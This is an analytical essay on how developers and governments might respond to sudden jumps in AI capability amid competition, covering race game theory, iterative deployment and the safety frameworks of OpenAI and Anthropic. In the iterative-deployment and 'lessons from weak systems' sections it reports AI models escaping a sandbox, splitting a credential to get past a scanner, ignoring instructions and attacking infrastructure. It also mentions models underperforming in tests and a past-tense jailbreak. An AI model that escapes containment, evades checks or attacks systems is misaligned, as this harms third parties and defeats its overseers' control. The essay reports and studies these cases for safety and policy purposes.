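# Responding to sudden jumps in AI capability when developers compete

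## What a capability jump is and why competition complicates the response

A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is much larger than expected from earlier progress. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, usually make smaller gains with each new model. They track these gains with evaluations, which are systematic tests, run before or after release, of what a model can do and what harm could result. They also plan around training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, because overall performance tends to rise predictably with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training compute is growing about fivefold a year for the models that use the most.

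Bengio and colleagues note that a specific capability can appear without warning even while overall performance climbs steadily. When this happens, the developer has to decide what to do with its new model while rivals continue their own work, and governments have to decide whether rules they wrote for weaker models are still adequate.

### Measuring a jump in years

A common way to measure the size of a jump is by how many years early it arrived. This measure comes from the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which the research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden advances it calls discontinuities.

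If a hypothetical capability index rises 10 points a year and last year's best model scored 100, the trend predicts a score of 110 today. A new model that scores 130 is 20 points above trend, which makes it a two-year jump. The procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the same answer. It converts the 30-point gain over last year's model into three years of progress at the trend rate, then subtracts the one year that passed.

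A two-year jump is too small for AI Impacts to record. The group counts only jumps of at least ten years' progress, and calls a jump large only if it reaches a hundred. Even the 2007 advance in chess programs, which its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts at a little over five years, falls below the minimum. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks.) But that minimum suits ships and bridges better than AI. At fivefold growth a year, two years of progress corresponds to a 25-fold increase in training compute, and a developer that far ahead of its rivals has a considerable lead. For AI, it makes sense to measure jumps in years of progress without the ten-year minimum.

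The number also depends on judgement more than its precision suggests, because somebody has to choose the trend and the metric. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a steeper, hyperbolic curve to the same history. The metric matters too, since AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were a jump of roughly 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but found no clear progress in the cost of that energy.

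Progress can be fast without involving a jump. If models beat the trend twice in a row, AI Impacts starts a new, steeper trend, and later models that keep to it no longer count as surprises. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) also distinguishes rapid progress from jumps. It adds that very rapid progress might give a company a decisive advantage over its competitors even if no single model leaps ahead, so the absence of jumps would not be very reassuring by itself.

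### Three events that look alike

Three quite different events can put the same step on a chart of test results.

The simplest kind of capability jump is an abrupt rise in underlying ability. For example, a developer finds a much better training method, and its next model really is far more capable than the last.

A threshold effect can occur without such a break. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the job in about 12 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. A nine-point gain in per-step accuracy, perhaps spread over several models, has turned a system that usually fails into one people can use. Jobs that need several skills at once behave similarly, since the weakest skill can hold back the rest. AI Impacts offers a reason to expect a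 milder effect in practice: a new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once, and people can usually cover for its weak spots in the meantime.

A jump can also be the late discovery of an ability that already existed. Often the cause is better elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Bengio and colleagues describe models that became much better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step. The other cause is secrecy. The leading companies have in-house models that are stronger than anything the public can use. When a company releases one, outsiders see a sudden jump, though the company's own staff may have seen gradual improvement.

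The developer's options depend on which of these has happened. After an abrupt rise, the developer probably holds the only copy of the new model and can still choose not to release it. After a threshold effect, rivals are probably close behind, because the underlying skill has been rising gradually and they may have been building it too. If somebody discovers an ability in a model that millions of people already use, it is too late to withhold the model. Evaluations may not show which of these has happened, because models sometimes perform below their real ability in tests. A low score last year is therefore weak evidence that the ability was missing then.

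### The available responses

There are not many things one can do about a jump, and most of them are in the developer's hands.

- Delay training. The developer that runs the training can stop it. A government can order a stop only where the law gives it that power.
- Withhold or restrict the model. The developer can keep it in-house or admit only vetted users. If it has already published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot call back the copies.
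- Add safeguards, which are protective measures meant to keep a system from causing harm, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The developer can do this, and so can companies that build products on the model. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Safeguards leak, however: Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simply putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training.
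- Warn others. The developer normally knows first. Its employees, outside testers and government institutes can also raise the alarm if they have access to the model and the freedom to speak.
- Change the law. Only legislatures, and regulators within their powers, can do this, though a company can ask for it, as Microsoft did over facial recognition. Major legislation typically takes years, and the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month.

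In most industries, a company that skimps on safety later loses customers and faces lawsuits. Askell and colleagues doubt that these penalties would do much after a capability jump. A company with a huge lead can profit from it before the market reacts, and a court can make a company compensate only for harm that is small enough for it to afford. They conclude that measures taken beforehand, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, may work better. Until such measures exist, much depends on what the developer itself has reason to do.

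### Two kinds of race

A developer's incentives after a capability jump depend on its rivals. If it holds a model back for more testing, it may lose customers to a developer that does not. Askell and colleagues describe how this pressure can escalate. When one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, the others see their chances of coming first shrink, so they cut their safety spending too. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they have not driven safety standards down in this way, most plausibly because regulators, courts and buyers keep those standards up, and these pressures are weaker in AI.

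Two small tables show why the details matter. Developers A and B have each seen a jump in capability, and each chooses to slow down or race. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a developer, taking into account everything, including the chance of disaster. A's number comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

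If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. So A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both slowing.

| Trust dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here winning alone is worth less than slowing together, perhaps because the winner is left with a system it built in a hurry. A does better by matching B's choice, since slowing yields 4 rather than 3 if B slows, and racing yields 1 rather than 0 if B races. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, in which both developers slow or both race, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do.

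Askell and colleagues give a general condition for how much trust that takes. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will slow. Slowing is the better choice for A when

*p* × (both slow) + (1 − *p*) × (A slows alone) > *p* × (A races alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both race).

Let *p* be the probability that a developer's rival shows restraint. In the trust dilemma, the developer does better by showing restraint if 4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition is 3*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which never holds, so the developer gains by racing even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint.

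The remedies therefore differ. In a trust dilemma, it can be enough to give each side good reason to believe the other will hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies the idea to governments, suggests that one side credibly commit to holding back if the other does, which gives the other a strong reason to agree. Inspections also help, as does anything that reduces the loss from holding back alone. If a developer that slows alone received a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0, the confidence it needs that the other will slow too would fall from one half to one third.

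None of that is enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides can believe each other's promises completely and still want to break their own. The payoffs have to change. A 2-point penalty for racing would turn the 4 into a 2 and the 1 into a −1, and slowing would then be better whatever the rival did. Law can impose a penalty like that, and liability or an enforceable contract might. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not every change that solves the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

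People disagree about which table describes AI. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, AI that could overwhelm any military, is a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that nobody built it, the paper reasons, because any system powerful enough to justify the race also brings a serious danger of war, of losing control of the system, and of wrecking the winner's own political order. Even so, restraint is fragile. In the paper's example, a government goes ahead if it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system it builds and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one if it does not.

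A developer that thinks the danger is slight may not see either kind of dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always race earn more than two who always play safe, until the risk of ruin from racing passes about 13 percent. Differing beliefs can also lead both developers to race. If B's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, B will race, and A will race in response even if A would much rather slow down with a partner it could trust.

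A jump can change which of the two games the developers face. If it leaves the next-best system years behind, it may raise the reward for racing alone, and raising that reward from 3 to 5 turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. A jump may also frighten everyone, which lowers the value of racing and makes a trust dilemma more likely. I see no general reason to expect either effect to outweigh the other.

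Real developers also interact repeatedly, which ordinarily makes cooperation easier because each can reward or punish what the other did last time. A developer using a state-based strategy, which game theorists call a Markov strategy, can't do this because it chooses its action based only on the current situation, such as how capable the models are and who leads. With a history-dependent strategy, a developer also considers past conduct, such as whether a rival kept a promise.

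People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do when a jump comes. Some would adjust to each system as it arrives, because its abilities and the state of the market are known by then. Others would set thresholds and safety margins in advance, so that reaching a given level of capability triggers a specific measure without further debate. A third group wants the leading developers to slow down together, because one that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a rival. Others would keep developing and focus on stronger defences, because they expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever any one company does.

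## The case for responding to each system as it arrives

OpenAI used to plan for a single moment at which AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) explains that the company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along the way. It argues that if progress is discontinuous, a developer can prepare for the decisive system only by treating today's weak ones as though they were dangerous. If progress is continuous, the best preparation for the next system is to learn from the current one, and releasing it helps safety. According to OpenAI, people who expected a jump thought releasing ChatGPT was harmful to safety, while those who expected steady progress thought it was a chance to learn.

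In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an economic argument that AI capability will improve continuously. Before anybody builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. The slightly worse one would already be very valuable, so many people will be trying to build it, and it will have changed the economy by the time the better one appears. Christiano still expected change to be fast, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, a doubling takes more than twenty years. His argument supports only the premise that there will be intermediate systems to learn from, not any conclusion about when to release a model.

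In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy for a different reason. They distinguish what AI can do from how people use it, and argue that even a large jump in test results leaves time to see what goes wrong. Companies must first turn a new method into products, and hospitals, courts and firms must then reorganise around them, which takes decades where mistakes are dangerous. OpenAI expects faster change, with AGI starting to transform the world within a few years. Slow adoption also does little to prevent misuse, since a criminal with a capable model can use it before institutions have adapted.

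### How the method works

OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment. In outline, the developer does the following:

1. It tests the model and gives it to a small group whose use it can watch.
2. It looks for failures and misuse that the tests missed.
3. It changes the model or its safeguards, and suspends access if it has to.
4. It widens access once the changes seem to work.
5. It builds what it has learned into the tests and training of the next model.

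OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work alone for very long periods behaved after staff began using it inside the company. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later.

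OpenAI suspended access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

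OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra in the same staged way. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and more defenders would get them later through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

### Was GPT-2 an exception?

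GPT-2 was a language model that could write a few paragraphs of plausible prose. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI now gives this staged release as its example of the discontinuous approach, in which a developer treats a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power.

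Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes that history. According to The Decoder, he argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. The sequence of releases supports him, since OpenAI put out a small version, watched what people did with it, and then put out a bigger one.

Brundage worries more about the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that he thinks the new account nudges OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 when it only suspected danger. A developer could follow all five steps above under either standard, but its choice of standard would greatly affect which models it released.

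Withholding GPT-2 did not keep similar models out of circulation for long. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published a replica of the full-size model, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

### Why not decide sooner?

The most concrete reason supporters give for leaving decisions until the system exists is that real use reveals what tests miss. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught the behaviour of its long-running model, and OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. Because methods for eliciting those abilities keep improving, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing the most severe risks, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

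This is good evidence for limited, monitored use, but much weaker evidence for wide release. OpenAI found the failures while only its own staff were using the model, so it could cut off access at once. Even then, although it quickly closed the public GitHub post, other participants had already copied the method, and six successive record-setting entries credited it. The copying did no harm because the method was only a faster way to train a small language model. If OpenAI's model had posted a working cyberattack, closing the page would have done little to contain it.

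A second reason is that forecasts are unreliable. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan "in a vacuum". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that large training runs are essentially experiments and that the results sometimes surprise the company. But the method relies on each model being only a modest step beyond the last, and a developer can't promise that if it can't predict its next model.

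Rules written early can also become outdated. OpenAI called the first edition of its framework, published in 2023, a living document, and by April 2025 it had moved persuasion out of the framework and split "model autonomy" into several separate risks. OpenAI also notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can gain new abilities with less training than earlier models needed. A rule based only on training compute might have missed them.

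But somebody has to write the new rule in time. OpenAI's framework reserves its top level, Critical, for models that could cause severe harm in a qualitatively new way. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still promising a revision on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Two weeks later it declared that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, in an announcement that still linked to the April 2025 edition.

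The remaining argument is that false alarms cost money and reduce trust. People who saw the warnings about GPT-2 come to little may take the next warning less seriously. Safeguards can also be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also conceded that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws.

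How much this matters depends on the harm at stake. Suppose that holding a model back does 1 unit of harm each time, and that only one alarm in ten is genuine. Holding back every time then does 10 units of harm for each real danger avoided, which is worthwhile only if the danger would have done more than 10. Holding back may well not be worthwhile to prevent misleading text of GPT-2's quality, but it plainly is to prevent an engineered pandemic, even if a hundred alarms in a row turn out to be false.

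### Following the market

Responding to each system as it arrives also means taking into account what competitors have already released. Before OpenAI releases a model with dangerous abilities, its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the model, its safeguards, and how much risk already exists because other companies have released similar models. The group is considering marginal risk, the extra danger that one more release adds. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent fewer attacks.

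The framework takes this a step further. If a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". (High is the level below Critical.) It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may then adjust only if

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
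- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement of the framework put it more briefly: "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

The conditions would stop two developers with the same clause from undercutting each other forever, because each has to stay above the other's standard. But one careless company could pull all the others down almost to its own standard. The condition on overall risk is also easier to meet than it looks, since each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk, even when the releases together add a lot. A later section uses game theory to examine whether rivals can sustain restraint with state-based strategies.

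The clause appears to remain in effect, at least until OpenAI finishes its promised revision. In May 2026, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. It released Astra without relying on the clause, arguing that Astra's own safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

Other developers have written similar provisions. Under the October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 makes the company's adoption of its own protocols partly dependent on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from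 the same month, builds a comparison with other available tools into its threshold, which depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

### Do lessons from weak systems carry over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the idea that developers can learn to make AI safe one system at a time. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) he argues that people can learn from failures only if they survive them, and that a system able to overpower humanity allows no second attempt. He also argues that many of the important problems will not appear in weaker systems. A weak model that would betray its makers if it could get away with it behaves well because it has no opportunity, so its good behaviour is not evidence of how a model with the opportunity would act.

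Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that there will be no second attempt at the decisive point, but argues that researchers can learn beforehand by deliberately producing small versions of the feared failures and testing remedies on them. He also expects less powerful systems to have sped up research enormously before any system could defeat humanity outright. He worries more that developers can move on without solving the problem, and that they have no clear way to tell which laboratory examples resemble the real danger. He thinks this makes the institutional problem much harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder. He also grants that the world could go from feeling large effects of AI to being unrecognisable within years, or possibly months, which would leave little time for several rounds of learning.

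There is now some evidence on the modest version of Christiano's claim. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. According to OpenAI, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attacked the infrastructure in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. So a lesson from one model seems to have carried over to the next. However, OpenAI was looking for a failure it already knew about, and both models are far less capable than the systems Yudkowsky has in mind. The incident also harmed another company during testing, before the stage at which a cautious release was supposed to limit the damage.

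OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which MIRI published, objects that the plan for superintelligence rests on unproven assumptions and asks OpenAI to take responsibility for proving them. Pachocki concedes much of Yudkowsky's point. He writes that as models get smarter, they meet situations less and less like their training, and the values they learned may not carry over. He also reports that OpenAI is losing some of its ability to catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning, which is a problem for a method that consists of noticing failures and correcting them.

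### OpenAI's position in autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that its experience with the long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Over the autumn it kept the idea of learning in stages but required much more evidence before release.

In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki expects "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" if AI stays on its current path. He may not mean jumps strictly, since he also describes progress as the fairly steady result of more computing power. Either way, he calls for extreme caution and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards. Later that month, OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, unless it can be done safely, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI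 risks*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the resulting procedure, in which a model needs one safety review before employees can use it and another before outsiders can. OpenAI accepts that this slows its releases, and says it has paused some training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards. It now thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of its research systems to test the barriers.

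## The case for fixing thresholds and margins in advance

Askell and colleagues doubt that lost customers and lawsuits would restrain a developer after a capability jump. They add that these penalties could also fail without a jump, because even continuous progress may be too fast for courts and regulators to keep up with. If it is, developers would also have less reason to cooperate, because the race would resemble a game they play only once. So the case for setting thresholds and margins in advance doesn't depend on a jump in capability, though it is strongest if one happens.

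A developer is also likely to judge better before it is under competitive pressure. Once it has a valuable new model and a rival close behind, it gains a great deal by reading a doubtful test result as a pass. If it has already published which safeguard each result requires, it can still change its mind, but employees and outsiders will be able to see that it has.

### What an if-then commitment contains

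In an if-then commitment, a developer promises in advance to take a specified measure if it finds a specified capability. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI. A complete commitment has five parts, which the example of biological weapons can illustrate.

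- The dangerous capability. Anthropic is concerned about models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon with catastrophic effects.
- The test. A developer might ask the model to find mistakes in a laboratory procedure and compare its answers with those of experts.
- The trigger level. This is the result at which the developer has to act, and it should lie below the point at which the model becomes dangerous.
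- The required safeguard. Anthropic uses a package it calls ASL-3, which includes filters on dangerous requests, checks on who gets exemptions from them, and protection against theft of the model's weights.
- The fallback. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer might keep the model in-house, withdraw it, or stop training stronger ones.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic first had to put the required safeguards in place and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need stronger ones. The follow-up is important after a jump because the model may have passed two thresholds since the last tests.

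The fallback, which is what a developer will do if a safeguard isn't ready, is usually the expensive part of a commitment. A developer that promises only the safeguard can miss its own deadline and carry on.

### How far below the danger the trigger must sit

A developer will not notice the moment a model crosses the trigger, and it can't build a safeguard overnight. The trigger therefore needs a safety margin. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not taken from any developer's framework, gives its size:

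margin = interval between tests + largest jump planned for + time needed to build the safeguard

Each term is in months of normal progress. Suppose the developer tests every three months, plans for a jump worth four months, and needs six months to build the safeguard. In the worst case, today's model scores just below the trigger and passes. By the next test, normal progress has added three months and a jump has added four, which puts the best model seven months past the trigger. The developer then takes six months to build the safeguard while its models keep improving, so the best model is 13 months past the trigger when the safeguard is ready. If models become dangerous before that point, the developer will have a dangerous model without the safeguard.

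Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

| Assumption | Interval | Jump | Building | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Development stops while the safeguard is built | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Tests every six months | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Progress at twice the normal speed | 6 | 4 | 12 | 22 |
| A two-year jump | 3 | 24 | 6 | 33 |

A developer that promises to stop can use a smaller margin. One that will not stop has to set its trigger lower by six months of progress, or have the safeguard ready in advance.

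When progress speeds up, a developer needs a larger margin because capabilities advance more each month than they did before. A margin that was adequate when the developer chose it can become too small even if the policy stays the same.

The method mostly stops working for a two-year jump, because a developer that expects the danger within the next 33 months would already be past its trigger and might as well start on the safeguard now. The formula also assumes accurate tests. If the tests understate a model's ability by two months of progress, the margin has to be two months larger.

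### The margins developers have chosen

Anthropic originally set numerical requirements. Its 2023 policy required tests at least every three months and a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra training compute. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current edition, gives a ninefold rise in effective compute per year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a sixfold buffer covers nearly ten months of progress. That is less than 13 months, but Anthropic had also promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and a developer that stops needs only seven months.

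A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them had lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict with confidence, using its existing techniques, how much more training would carry a model over a threshold, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, though a developer would want a buffer precisely in case they jumped. Anthropic added that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

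The October 2024 edition replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates and a general requirement to show that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had forced staff to rush. A fourfold rise in effective compute would trigger a test sooner. Anthropic had good reasons for both changes. But a longer interval requires a larger margin, and after the revision nobody outside the company could check whether the margin had grown.

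Google DeepMind also began by setting testing intervals. Its first framework, in May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after its main run. The 2025 editions describe early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold, meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next tests. The company gives no figure for how large a jump might be or how long it would need to build safeguards.

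OpenAI uses two capability levels instead of a measured margin. Under its April 2025 framework, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Reaching High can therefore serve as advance warning of Critical. But OpenAI defines the levels by the kind of harm a model could do, so the time between them could be two years or two months. With Astra, it was too short for OpenAI to finish the revision it had promised.

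None of the three companies has published a margin with a separate allowance for jumps. Anthropic's buffer came closest, and it lasted 13 months.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite that ended the company's basic promise to stop if it couldn't make its models safe. Earlier editions had committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, although they included an escape clause about rivals.

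Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it cannot commit to the industry list on its own. The lists differ most at the threshold for AI that automates research. The industry list calls for a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal a model's weights and cause a catastrophe with them, and that even the company's chief executive could not misuse its internal models. On its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, systematic checks on how Claude behaves, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards.

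Anthropic's reason for revising its safety pledge is the collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that the company also blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

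Anthropic also found the old format too rigid, because it listed specific controls for future levels of capability. The company now asks what sort of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, and leaves open how the developer makes its models safe.

Part of the promise to pause remains in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

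- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

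But if three developers are within months of one another and one of them is careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. This is probably the most dangerous case, and it is the one in which the old policy would have mattered most.

Anthropic also began setting public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. In the reports, it assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve any decision to go ahead largely because rivals are creating similar risks anyway.

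In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. He still regards them as promises that people had relied on, and thinks breaking them made trust harder to establish among companies and between companies and governments.

In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz describes the new text as a plan of action with no real commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic is in the lead and doesn't meet the standards it recommends to everyone.

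GovAI is more sympathetic. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both assessments seem fair to me. Anthropic says the situation that would have tested the old promise had not arisen, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it. But it withdrew the promise when it foresaw that keeping it would hurt the company, and rivals have little reason to hold back in return for a promise that lasts only until then.

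Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but the clarification does not require it to pause. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and in July it revised the one for automated research.

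### Vague thresholds

Automated research is the hardest of these thresholds to pin down. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if AI capabilities are advancing, or it expects them to advance, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

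In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold meant twice the progress in capabilities, because some readers had thought it meant twice the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded the case in which AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down by as much, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That autumn METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October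 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A threshold of two lies inside that interval, so the estimate can't establish whether it was crossed.

Anthropic's statements changed within days. As it prepared to sell shares to the public, it wrote in an amended prospectus that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 9 November Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

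Acting on expected progress is a sensible kind of safety margin, but its size is unknown. Anthropic has also admitted that it did not always notice past accelerations immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Crossing the threshold also has modest consequences. Once Anthropic concludes that a model is highly capable, it must get an outside review of any Risk Report on that model from which it has removed important information, and the promises about competitors can come into force, but it doesn't automatically have to stop.

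One reply to the objection that thresholds are vague is that a developer can act even when it is unsure whether a model has crossed one. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but found it increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. This worked because publishing a report takes relatively little effort. If crossing the threshold required a six-month pause, a company with the same doubt would have a much stronger reason to decide that the threshold was still some way off.

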